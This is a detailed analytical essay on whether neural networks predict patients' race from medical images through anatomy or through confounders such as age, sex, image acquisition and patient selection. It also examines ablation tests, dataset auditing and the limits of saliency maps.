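This arithmetic shows only that the weak-cue explanation is possible. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks do predict race from other traits, using ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks to separate White from non-White patients while varying the proportion of men in each group. The AUC was 0.57 when the sexes were balanced. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC a network achieved when identifying sex, as the dataset approached one where all the White patients were men and all the others were women. When they varied age instead, the AUC rose towards 0.85.

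This shows that a network will use sex to predict race if the sex imbalance between racial groups is large enough, but not that sex matters much in ordinary data, where the imbalance is far smaller. In one of the hospital systems that Duffy and colleagues studied, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. A model given only a patient's sex would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of 0.52.

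Duffy and colleagues conclude that the prediction of race from heart videos could come mostly from such differences between groups. This is reasonable for their data, because a simple model given only the patients' other diagnoses had an AUC of 0.62, about the same as the networks trained on a single view of the heart at that hospital. On chest X-rays the gap is much larger (0.65 versus 0.97), and Duffy and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to other kinds of image.

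Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tried something similar with chest X-rays. They took a network trained on Stanford images to separate White from non-White patients and tested it on groups of Boston patients with different mixtures of men and women. The groups ranged from one in which every White patient was a man and every non-White patient a woman to one in which the reverse was true. The AUC fell from about 0.93 at one extreme to 0.87 at the other. When they did the same with patients under and over 40, it fell from about 0.93 to 0.85.

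One study concludes that the prediction of race "may primarily be mediated" by other features, but its results suggest that age and sex are not the main ones. If the network had recognised White patients mainly by their being men, it would have got most patients wrong once all the White patients were women. Its AUC would have fallen well below 0.5, but it stayed at 0.87. Age and sex seem to shift the network's score slightly, but most of the information comes from elsewhere.

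### Testing the same network or training a new one

The middle column of the table of damaged images is important because the table includes two kinds of test, which measure different things. In some, the team trained a network on normal X-rays and then tested it on damaged ones. In others, they trained a new network on the damaged images.

Training a new network on the damaged images shows whether they still contain enough information to predict race, but not what the original network was using. Suppose the original network relied on the fine texture of bone. Heavily shrunken images would lose that texture, so a network trained on them might learn to use the width of the shoulders instead. Its success would show that shoulder width is informative, but not whether the original network used it. The good scores on low-pass images, high-pass images and small squares may therefore not all come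 from the same cue. It is correct to say that "race information persisted", but the phrase can suggest that one cue survived every kind of damage.

When the original network scores lower on damaged images, the damage may have removed the cue, or it may have made the images too unfamiliar for the network to process properly. For example, the original network scored only 0.59 to 0.64 on blurred X-rays, but a new network trained on images shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels, which also lack fine detail, scored 0.90 or more. The two tests used different network designs, and the blurring may have been more severe than the shrinking. Even so, the original network's low score shows only how that network handles blurred images, not that they contain little information about race.

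Blanking out the lungs has the same drawback, because it creates a sharp-edged black shape that no real X-ray contains. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, warn that a network can treat such edges themselves as a cue. The edges also preserve the outline of the lungs, so the image still shows their size and shape. This makes it hard to explain why the score was higher without the lungs (0.85 to 0.87) than with the lungs alone (0.68 to 0.74). The information may lie mostly outside the lungs, or the lungs-only images may look less like an X-ray.

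### Why removing one part at a time shows so little

Ablation means removing part of an input to see whether a model still works. It can find a part that the model can't do without, but it will miss any part that has a substitute. Suppose a hospital prints the word "portable" in two corners of every bedside X-ray, and a network relies entirely on that label. Covering either corner alone wouldn't affect the network, because it could use the label in the other corner. Someone who tried each corner in turn would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

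The Boston images contain this kind of redundancy. The top left square alone gave an AUC of 0.87 for White patients, but a network trained without that square still scored 0.91. When Banerjee and colleagues filtered the images, they obtained an AUC of 0.87 from a middle band of detail alone and 0.91 from everything except that band. Removing each square or band in turn therefore makes it look unimportant, even though it is informative on its own.

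The scores with one square missing were all slightly below the 0.94 for the whole image. But the drop was about the same whichever square was missing, even the bottom centre one, which carries very little information. A difference in how the team trained the networks would explain this uniform drop better than the removal of any particular cue.

Researchers would have to remove parts in combination to find out which can replace which. Nine squares can be kept or removed in 512 ways. The study tried 18 of the 510 that remain after excluding the complete and blank images. Nine of these had a single square left, and nine had a single square missing.

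These 18 results suggest that the nine squares contain some of the same information. The formula for adding cues predicts that nine squares with independent information would together have an AUC above 0.99, but the same type of network reached only 0.94 on the whole image. The formula is an idealisation, and a network may not extract everything an image contains, but these limitations probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

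Researchers often describe the cue as "diffuse". Sutariya and Petersen, for example, write that the prediction of race depends on features distributed throughout the X-ray. This accurately describes where networks can find the information, but not what the information is. The cue would look diffuse if it consisted of many local differences, each in its own part of the body, or if it were a single property of the whole image, such as contrast, which a network could measure equally well in almost any square. The overlap between the squares is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Contrast depends partly on the patient's body, but also on the X-ray machine, its settings and the image-processing software, none of which were among the recorded variables that the team combined at Emory.

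## How image acquisition and patient selection can reveal group membership

Contrast is one of many properties of a chest X-ray that depend on the hospital as well as the patient. An image's acquisition parameters are the settings and circumstances in which staff took and processed it. If these differ on average between racial groups, a network can use them to predict race. They might differ because staff treat the groups differently, or because of patient selection, meaning that members of the groups come for X-rays at different places or at different stages of illness.

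### From the patient to the file

In a chest X-ray, the beam usually travels from back to front through a standing patient and from front to back through a patient in bed. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) notes that a back-to-front image suggests a patient in better health. The heart's apparent size differs between the two views. The top of the image also differs, because standing patients roll their shoulders forward, which moves the shoulder blades away from the lungs, and patients in bed usually can't.

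Next comes the exposure. The voltage of the X-ray tube determines how penetrating the X-rays are, and the current multiplied by the time determines how many there are. After crossing a thickness x of tissue, X-rays of a single energy have the intensity

I = I₀e^(−μx), or equivalently ln I = ln I₀ − μx

where I₀ is the starting intensity and μ is how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays of that energy. Doubling the number of X-rays doubles I₀, which adds the same constant to ln I everywhere in the image, and software can easily subtract a constant. Raising the voltage lowers μ, and lowers it more for bone than for soft tissue, so the ribs stand out less. That is harder to undo. (A real beam mixes energies and scatters inside the body, so the formula is a simplification.)

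The number of X-rays also affects the grain of the image. If a spot on the detector receives N X-rays on average, the count varies by about √N, or 1/√N of the average. With a quarter as many X-rays, the image is twice as grainy.

These settings depend partly on the patient's body. Larger patients need more radiation, and many machines stop the exposure automatically once enough has reached the detector. An exposure setting can therefore be a rough measure of the patient's size, which makes it hard to separate technical cues from anatomical ones.

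The radiographer also narrows the beam to the area of interest, so the amount of neck, arms and abdomen in view varies. The detector may be a plate that a separate machine scans afterwards, or a panel that measures the X-rays directly. *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* (2020) lists detector technology and beam direction among the factors that could bias a classifier, but its own check found no clear effect of either on the detection of COVID-19.

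The manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast, and the hospital stores the result in a medical format that usually has thousands of grey levels. Researchers often reduce these to 256. Burns and colleagues did so by dividing each pixel by the brightest value in the image and multiplying by 255. Under this rule, one bright object can darken the rest of the exported image. Tissue with a stored value of 1,000 becomes about 128 if the brightest pixel is 2,000, but about 64 if a metal object raises the maximum to 4,000.

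### Where the groups can diverge

Groups can differ at any of these steps. One group may live near a hospital with older detectors, or doctors may order imaging for milder symptoms in one group than in the other.

Duffy and colleagues report data on patients whose doctors had ordered a heart ultrasound at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Chronic kidney disease was on record for 41% of the videos of Black patients and 25% of those of White patients. Coronary artery disease was on record for 28% and 36%, respectively. These figures reflect how common the diseases are, who gets diagnosed and who gets referred, and the data do not separate these factors.

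Gichoya and colleagues presume that imaging in Boston and at Stanford was independent of race, which is hard to accept given how Chen and colleagues describe the two collections in their study of health insurance. The Boston patients had been in intensive care or the emergency department. The Stanford images came from inpatient and outpatient centres and span almost 15 years, long enough for a hospital to replace much of its equipment and for the population it serves to change.

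Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) disputes the presumption. Sutariya and Petersen cite it as finding that technical parameters, such as view position (the direction from which staff take the image), contribute a great deal to race detection. If so, view position is part of the signal, but the reason it is linked to race would still be unknown, as in the invented example.

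Lotter also reports, in the paper's title, that mitigating these factors "reduces underdiagnosis bias". *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely labelling a patient as healthy. Sutariya and Petersen note that standard networks underdiagnose Black patients more often, but that the gap tends to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases. The two findings are compatible, since older and sicker patients are also more likely to have their X-rays taken in bed.

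In the invented example, bedside imaging was used for 40% of one group and 20% of the other, which gave an AUC of 0.60. Five such differences, independent of one another within each group, would together give 0.75, and it would take about 35 to reach 0.97. Modest differences in acquisition can therefore easily produce a moderate AUC, but acquisition differences would have to be very numerous or much larger than this to explain the chest X-ray results by themselves.

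### Race from grey levels alone

Burns and colleagues predicted race from lists of grey levels, which contain no shapes, so the signal cannot be the outline of the ribs or the heart. It could be the distribution of brightness, but almost every step from the patient to the image file affects that distribution.

Images of Black patients had more pixels at the dark levels from 10 to 65, which mostly correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs. They had fewer at levels 170 to 190, which correspond to bone and some organs. More background could mean that the patients were slimmer, or just that staff had framed the images more loosely.

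Black patients were also younger on average than White patients at each source in the table below. Assuming ages follow a bell curve, the means and standard deviations in the paper are enough to calculate how well age alone would separate the two groups.

| Source of images | Mean age, Black patients | Mean age, White patients | AUC from age alone (calculated) | Best AUC from grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
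| Boston | 54.5 | 62.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Minnesota | 46.6 | 60.8 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Indiana, one hospital | 40.4 | 53.2 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Indiana, three other hospitals | 49.5 | 60.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Age alone would do about as well as the grey levels, so the grey levels may work by revealing age. Burns and colleagues report that they could not predict a patient's age band from grey levels, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because grey levels did differ between age bands in their statistical test.

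A better test used 5,718 images of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken at Emory on the same model of machine, at a fixed voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. Grey levels still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.69. Age, sex and these settings therefore cannot fully explain the result, though body build and image framing still could.

The effect of the individual settings is less clear. In the larger set of images from that machine model, the AUC for Black versus White patients was 0.65 with no restrictions, 0.74 with the voltage fixed, 0.66 with the exposure restricted and 0.62 with both. The rise after fixing the voltage suggests that voltage differences were not the cue. But for Black patients versus everyone else, the AUC with both restrictions was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Something had presumably gone wrong in training that network, so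 the differences between these results are weak evidence.

Sutariya and Petersen tested contrast in another way. They trained a network on Boston X-rays to diagnose disease, then trained a classifier to predict race from the network's features. When they first evened out the contrast within small tiles of each image, the AUC for race stayed at 0.64 in Boston and 0.62 at Stanford. When they instead cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, it stayed at 0.64 in Boston but fell to 0.59 at Stanford.

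The cropping result suggests that some of what carried over between the hospitals came from outside the lungs, either from the arms, neck and abdomen themselves or from how much of them staff had left in view. The contrast result is harder to interpret, because the network had learned to diagnose disease, so its features held little information about race to begin with, and because the adjustment leaves shapes intact. The contrast result does show that a standard contrast correction is not a remedy.

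### Heart ultrasound

Duffy and colleagues trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from 99,909 Stanford patients and tested them on held-back Stanford videos and on videos from Cedars-Sinai. They conclude that age and sex predictions carried over between the hospitals but race predictions did not carry over well.

| Attribute | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
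| Black patients versus the rest (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian patients versus the rest (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White patients versus the rest (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Age (average error, years) | 7.40 | 9.29 |

These figures don't quite support the contrast, because the AUC for sex fell by 0.08 and none of the scores for race fell by more than that. Sex was easy to predict at Stanford and race was not, so after a similar drop the predictions of sex were still useful but those of race were poor.

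When the team trained a network on the same view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai, it was even worse at predicting race, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60 on the hospital's own patients. Yet the Stanford network had reached 0.63 to 0.71 on videos from Cedars-Sinai, so those videos must contain information about race that the local network did not learn. One possible reason is that Cedars-Sinai supplied more videos than Stanford but from far fewer patients (28,450 with this view).

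This weakens one of the arguments for confounding, that the patients' other diagnoses predicted race about as well (AUC 0.62) as a network trained on a single view of the heart. When the team combined the networks for all four views, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.71. Recorded diagnoses can't fully explain that, although the severity of those diseases might. None of this affects the team's experiments with artificial imbalances of age and sex.

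Race is still much easier to predict from chest X-rays than from heart ultrasound videos, for several possible reasons. Duffy and colleagues note that the usual ultrasound measurements of the heart hardly vary with race. A chest X-ray also shows the skeleton, the shoulders and the soft tissue around them, and reveals more about how the image was taken. The ultrasound videos show a narrow sector around the heart, and the team removed everything outside it.

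The videos were also small, at 112 × 112 pixels. Resolution is probably not the main reason, because networks could predict race from chest X-rays of 80 × 80 pixels with an AUC of at least 0.90. The wider view is a more promising explanation, but it adds information about both anatomy and acquisition, so it does not make anatomy the more likely source.

### Beans, beer and insurance

Researchers can gauge how much networks extract from circumstances by training them to predict something that should have no anatomical basis. Hill, Koback and Schilling predicted diet from knee X-rays. According to Dartmouth Health, where the study was based, the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and the team did not present the predictions as medically meaningful. ZME Science gives success rates of 63% for people who avoid refried beans and 73% for people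 who avoid beer. If these figures are accuracies, as ZME Science calls them, they can't be compared with an AUC, because a model that always gave the more common answer could also have high accuracy.

Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year a knee X-ray was taken. The obvious explanation is that equipment or procedures changed, although the participants also got older during the study, and a network may have picked up some of that. If an image reveals the year, machine or clinic, a network can use that information to predict any trait that happens to vary with it, including diet and possibly race.

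Chen and colleagues tested three network designs for predicting health insurance from the Boston images, and these had AUCs of 0.62, 0.67 and about 0.70. Using the design that scored 0.67, they blanked out each ninth of the image in turn, and the AUC was still 0.65 to 0.67. When they kept only one ninth, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.64, and the upper and middle parts of the chest were the most informative. This resembles the results for race, where most squares were informative but none was indispensable.

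Chen and colleagues argue that tubes or wires are unlikely to produce such a pattern, and think it fits their idea that living conditions leave marks on the body. They acknowledge that positioning and exposure could also be responsible. Beam direction is an obvious candidate because it changes where the collarbones and shoulder blades appear in the upper part of the image. Restricting the study to normal X-rays does not remove this cue, since people with normal lungs also have X-rays in bed. Repeating the experiment with only one beam direction would test whether this cue explains the pattern.

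Insurance is also associated with race. Among the Boston patients used for training, 43.5% of White patients and 27.1% of Black patients had private insurance. The network does not rely mainly on race to predict insurance, but a network that predicts race could use the same signals of insurance status, which would slightly improve its performance.

### Auditing a dataset for such cues

Researchers usually find these cues one at a time, often by accident. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic method called G-AUDIT, developed by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It estimates two quantities for every recorded property of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of collection.

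Utility is how much the property A reveals about the label Y that a network will have to predict. The measure is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. For two equally large groups, H(Y) is 1 bit. If staff take 40% of one group's X-rays and 20% of the other's at the bedside, knowing whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside reduces the uncertainty about group membership by only about 0.035 bits.

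Detectability is how well a network can recover the property from the image. To measure it, the auditors train a network to predict the property and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. When the label affects the image, as a disease does, they train a separate network for each value of the label, so that a property does not seem detectable merely because the disease is. A property is a likely shortcut if its utility and detectability are both high.

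Drenkow and colleagues applied this method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or not. The year of collection and the height and width of the original image had the highest utility, at about 0.05, and detectability of 0.86 to 0.89. Age had utility of 0.035 but detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility. The image dimensions were detectable even though the team had resized and cropped every photograph to the same size, presumably because the original dimensions vary with the camera and the clinic, which leave other traces in the image.

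Patient selection can affect how images are acquired. Mathias Unberath, a member of the team, gave The Jerusalem Post the example of a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic that use different cameras. Patients with suspected cancer go to the cancer clinic, where staff often place a ruler beside the lesion. The camera and the ruler then predict cancer, though neither has anything to do with the disease.

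The paper does not apply the method to chest X-rays or to the prediction of race, but it could be used for both. Race would be the label, and the properties would be beam direction, voltage, machine, department, year and whether the patient was an inpatient. The audit would show which of these properties both differ between racial groups and leave a detectable trace. It could not find a property that nobody had recorded. Because it measures the data rather than the network, it would identify candidate properties but not show which of them a given network uses.

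### Does accuracy across hospitals and machines rule these cues out?

Those who think networks infer race from a signal in the body can point to external validation. Networks can learn the quirks of a particular hospital, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-ray came from. But a network that relied on such quirks to predict race should do badly on images from other hospitals, and Gichoya and colleagues found only a small drop in performance.

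They also found that networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site still predicted race well. Burns and colleagues found that networks using the whole image had an AUC of 0.99 on X-rays from one model of machine, and that fixing the voltage, restricting the exposure or doing both made no difference. The model was the Carestream DRX-Revolution, a mobile bedside unit, so most of these images probably had the same beam direction too. This is strong evidence that the networks don't need differences in any of those settings to predict race.

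However, hospitals can have more in common than their patients' anatomy. Radiographers learn similar routines, and manufacturers sell the same equipment to many hospitals. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that both of their hospitals mostly used the same model of ultrasound machine, which may have helped their networks transfer from one to the other. Hospitals can also select patients for imaging in similar ways. If Black patients across the United States more often reach hospital through the emergency department, a network that detects emergency patients will predict race better than chance in Boston, Atlanta and California.

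Using one model of machine also does not make the patients comparable. In the same Emory images, Burns and colleagues could predict with about 83% accuracy whether someone was an emergency patient, an inpatient or an outpatient. Their score averaged over the three categories was 0.61 to 0.63, while always giving the same answer would score at most 0.33. The images therefore still showed signs of where patients were treated, even with the machine and its settings held constant. Those signs could reflect illness, or how staff in each department position and frame their patients.

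*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, a Michigan study, reported an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race in patients with acute respiratory failure. Gichoya and colleagues discuss this result as a conflict with their own. All the patients in the Michigan study were seriously ill, so they should have differed less than usual in severity and place of care. A lower AUC would be expected if patient selection normally contributes a lot to the prediction.

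But the dataset had only 1,296 X-rays, the score's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79, and the researchers adjusted only the final layers of a network trained on other collections. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this training method caused the low score. Training the same network the same way on an equally small random sample of hospital patients would show whether the Michigan patients' illness made a difference.

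Burns and colleagues propose a study that collects new X-rays using one machine, configuration and protocol, and controls for body mass index and disease. This would remove most differences in acquisition. Differences in patient selection would remain if the participants were people doctors had referred for an X-ray, so the researchers would also need to recruit from the general population, whether or not people were ill.

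## What saliency maps show and what they leave out

Collecting new X-rays under a single protocol would be slow and expensive. It is much cheaper to work out which parts of an image affect the score of a network that already predicts race. The usual result is a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by its supposed contribution to the output. Software normally lays the map over the original image, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the network has been trained. There are many ways to define a pixel's contribution, and they can produce different maps for the same network and image.

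### How to compute a saliency map

Let S(x) be the network's score for an image x, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets brighter:

gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Computing the gradient of the network's score with respect to a pixel requires no assumption about what the image would look like without that pixel, but the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixel. If the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels that the network depends on.

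Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that try to fix this. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness:

(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

This treats black as the absence of anything, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it.

Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit. The user chooses a baseline image b, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight path from b to the real image:

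IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The map divides S(x) − S(b), the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, among the pixels. The baseline is usually completely black and is meant to represent an image with no features. On a chest X-ray, though, black is a measurement showing that there was air, or nothing at all, between the tube and the detector.

Occlusion covers a pixel or region with some fill value r and records how far the score drops:

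occlusionᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ replaced by r)

It assumes the network can process the altered image normally, which is as doubtful here as it was for the X-rays with blanked-out lungs.

Grad-CAM, which Gichoya's team used, works on the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer consists of many small grids, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each position. If Aᵏ is the grid for feature k and Z is the number of cells in it, Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight equal to its average gradient, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

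αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In a DenseNet121 given images of 224 × 224 pixels, each grid is 7 × 7, so the map has only 49 values, which software enlarges to cover the whole image. The method assumes that each cell describes the matching part of the image, but a cell also draws on the area around it. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so the map omits any evidence against the label.

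### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightnesses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the network's score is their mean, 0.5. We know what this network does, so we can see how well each method describes it.

| Method | Pixel at 0.9 | Pixel at 0.5 | Pixel at 0.4 | Pixel at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
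| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.025 | −0.125 | −0.150 | −0.200 |
| Occlusion with black | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey (0.5) | 0.100 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.075 |

The gradient is the same for all four pixels, which is correct because the network treats them alike. But gradient × input assigns 45% of the attribution to the brightest pixel. Grad-CAM would do the same if the last layer contained only one feature map and that map were a copy of the image.

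All of these numbers are correct, and the network and image are the same with either baseline. With a black baseline, the map divides the difference between the image's score of 0.5 and a score of 0 among the pixels, and the brightest pixel contributes most. With a white baseline, it divides the difference between 0.5 and 1, of which the darkest pixel accounts for 40% and the brightest for only 5%.

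On an X-ray, the brightest pixels are mostly bone. If a network predicted race from overall brightness, gradient × input would highlight the ribs and spine, and a researcher who already suspected that the network used bone density would take this as confirmation. This is plausible because an X-ray's grey levels carry some information about race even without the pixels' positions.

Some methods can also miss a cue altogether. In the earlier example of the word "portable" printed in two corners, covering either label alone made no difference. The gradient can miss both labels in the same way. If the score is the number of visible labels, capped at 1, slightly fading one label leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline that has no labels, would correctly give each label half the credit.

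### What maps showed about sex and race

Poplin and colleagues made 100 maps for each attribute they predicted from retinal photographs. They mixed the maps together and gave them to three ophthalmologists, who didn't know which attribute each map was for. The doctors ticked off the structures that each map highlighted, which could be several. The table shows how often they agreed that a map highlighted a given structure.

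| Attribute | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Long-term blood sugar | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The optic disc stands out for sex, since no other attribute exceeded 33%. The maps must therefore reflect something the networks learned about sex in particular. The vessels are less informative because they dominate the maps for several different attributes. The networks might use a different property of the vessels for each attribute, or they might all be partly estimating age, and the maps would look the same either way.

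A nonspecific map does not seem to mean that the cue is weak. Poplin's main network predicted systolic and diastolic blood pressure about equally well, accounting for 36% of the variation in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic pressure. Yet the systolic maps nearly always highlighted vessels, while the diastolic maps rarely did.

The paper's abstract states that the models "used distinct aspects of the anatomy to generate each prediction". But the maps came from smaller networks, separate from the one that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. These smaller networks used a mechanism called soft attention, which calculates a weight for each location and uses the weights to make the prediction. Poplin and colleagues acknowledge that these networks were less powerful. The stronger network could have reached its higher accuracy by using other parts of the eye.

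For race, the maps were even less helpful. Banerjee and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, including some images the networks had misclassified. Five radiologists examined them and found no structure that the maps consistently highlighted. In the published article, Gichoya and colleagues describe the maps as "non-contributory".

The team also tested whether the highlighted areas mattered. For each chest X-ray from Boston, they covered the highlighted pixels with the smallest rectangle containing them all, then gave the masked image to the original network. The preprint's table shows the AUC falling from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and White patients and from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients, but its text gives a minimum of 0.86, and the published article gives a minimum of 0.67.

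Whichever figure is right, the rest of the image still contained a usable signal. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a rectangle that covers scattered highlights may also cover a lot of other tissue, and the network had not been trained on X-rays with a rectangle missing. Placing a rectangle of the same size at random would have been a useful comparison. If that had lowered the AUC just as much, the highlighted areas would have had no special importance.

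A new network trained on the masked images could learn to predict race partly from the shape of the mask. This is because the saliency map determines the size and position of each rectangle, and the map depends on the original network's response to the patient.

### Why a location does not name a feature

Even if a saliency map correctly shows that a network uses the optic disc to predict sex, the cue could be the disc's size, colour or tilt, the way the vessels emerge from it, or how dark the tissue around it is. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) explain that saliency maps in general show where a network found its information but not what it found there. They describe a study that used a network designed to be interpretable. The network found most of its evidence for male eyes in the optic disc and for female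 eyes in the macula, the area around the centre of vision, but the study did not identify the specific features.

A chest X-ray raises the same difficulty. If a map highlighted the shoulders, a researcher would learn almost nothing about whether the cue is anatomical, because the network might be responding to the shape of the bones, the amount of muscle, the position of the shoulder blades or the contrast between bone and soft tissue. Bone shape and muscle are facts about the body, but the position of the shoulder blades depends partly on whether the patient was standing, and the contrast depends partly on the tube voltage.

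Some cues don't have a specific location. Contrast and grain are properties of the whole image, but a saliency map has to assign them to particular regions. Other cues are relationships, such as the width of the heart compared with the width of the chest. A map might highlight the edges of both, but it could not show that the network divides one width by the other. A network can also use the absence of something, such as monitoring wires, and there is no obvious place to mark an absence on a map.

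A map also shows what one network relies on, not everything in the image that differs between groups. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, notes that a classifier can succeed with a minimal set of features, so maps based on it leave out other relevant parts of the image. Many parts of a chest X-ray contain similar information about race, so two networks could have equal AUCs and very different maps.

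A saliency map that highlights the lungs does not prove that a network is ignoring shortcuts, although people sometimes read it that way. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 chest X-rays, found that they centred on the lungs, and concluded that the model ignored spurious cues in the borders. But averaging would hide a text marker that appeared in a different place on each film, and a shortcut based on contrast or exposure would be present inside the lungs as well as outside them.

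### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some published methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. They devised two tests to check for this problem.

In one test of saliency maps, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different from the trained network's. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot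 explain how images relate to labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after the team randomised every layer.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the label, but the picture remained recognisable. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply the gradients by the image, or by its difference from a baseline, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are. On an X-ray, such a map will tend to trace the patient's skeleton even if the network is useless.

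Those experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and later work has qualified their results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, any reasonable map will highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything. When that study used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the sanity check.

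Researchers have since applied the same check to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer designed to make each patch's contribution easy to read, and that model's saliency maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. This is encouraging, but the result applies only to one purpose-built model, not to standard transformers.

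These checks can show that a map is unrelated to the network, but not that it is correct. For example, a program that drew random blobs, using the network's weights to seed its random numbers, would pass the weight test perfectly. Grad-CAM was a reasonable choice for the race study by the standard of these checks. It would also be useful to train a network on shuffled race labels and see whether radiologists could tell its maps from the real ones.

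### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

To test this, researchers need a network that relies on a cue they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such networks by altering the training images. For a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they altered the images of prepubescent children by adding a hospital's initials, adding stripes or blurring the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

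They then checked that the networks had learned to rely on the cue. A network counted as relying on it if adding the cue to an ordinary image changed the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

The team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue. On this scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. For the hand X-rays with initials, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected the initials could have confirmed the suspicion. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

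The maps also produced many false alarms. When the team gave the same marked hand X-rays to a normal network, which ignored the initials, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the initials (0.76) than for the one that relied on them (0.71). A sharp, high-contrast object can show up on a map even when the network doesn't use it.

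The hardest case is when an inspector doesn't know about the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from tampered and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their results are slightly more favorable to the maps than that conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two sets of maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But an inspector would have no normal network to compare with, and a difference between two maps doesn't show what caused it.

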